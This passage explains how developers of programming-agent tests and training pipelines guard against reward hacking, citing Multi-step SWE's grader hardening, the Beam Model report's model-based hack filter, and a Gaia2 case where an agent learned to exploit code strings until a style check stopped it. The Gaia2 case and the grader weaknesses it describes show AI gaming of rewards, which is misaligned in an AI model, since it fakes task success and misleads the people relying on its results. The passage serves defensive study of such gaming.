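
Developers can look for weaknesses in their proxies before training starts. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, describes testing its graders with submissions designed to earn credit without doing the work. It also replaces some proxies with more direct checks. For example, its grader reads a program's version from the running application instead of from a settings file that the agent could edit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second check during training, in which a language model inspects solutions that pass the tests and gives zero reward to those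 it judges to be hacks. This check is still a proxy, and training will favour any hacks that it misses.

Designers also can't foresee every exploit. Gaia2's developers discovered the code strings only after an agent had learned to use them, and then stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the agent's output.
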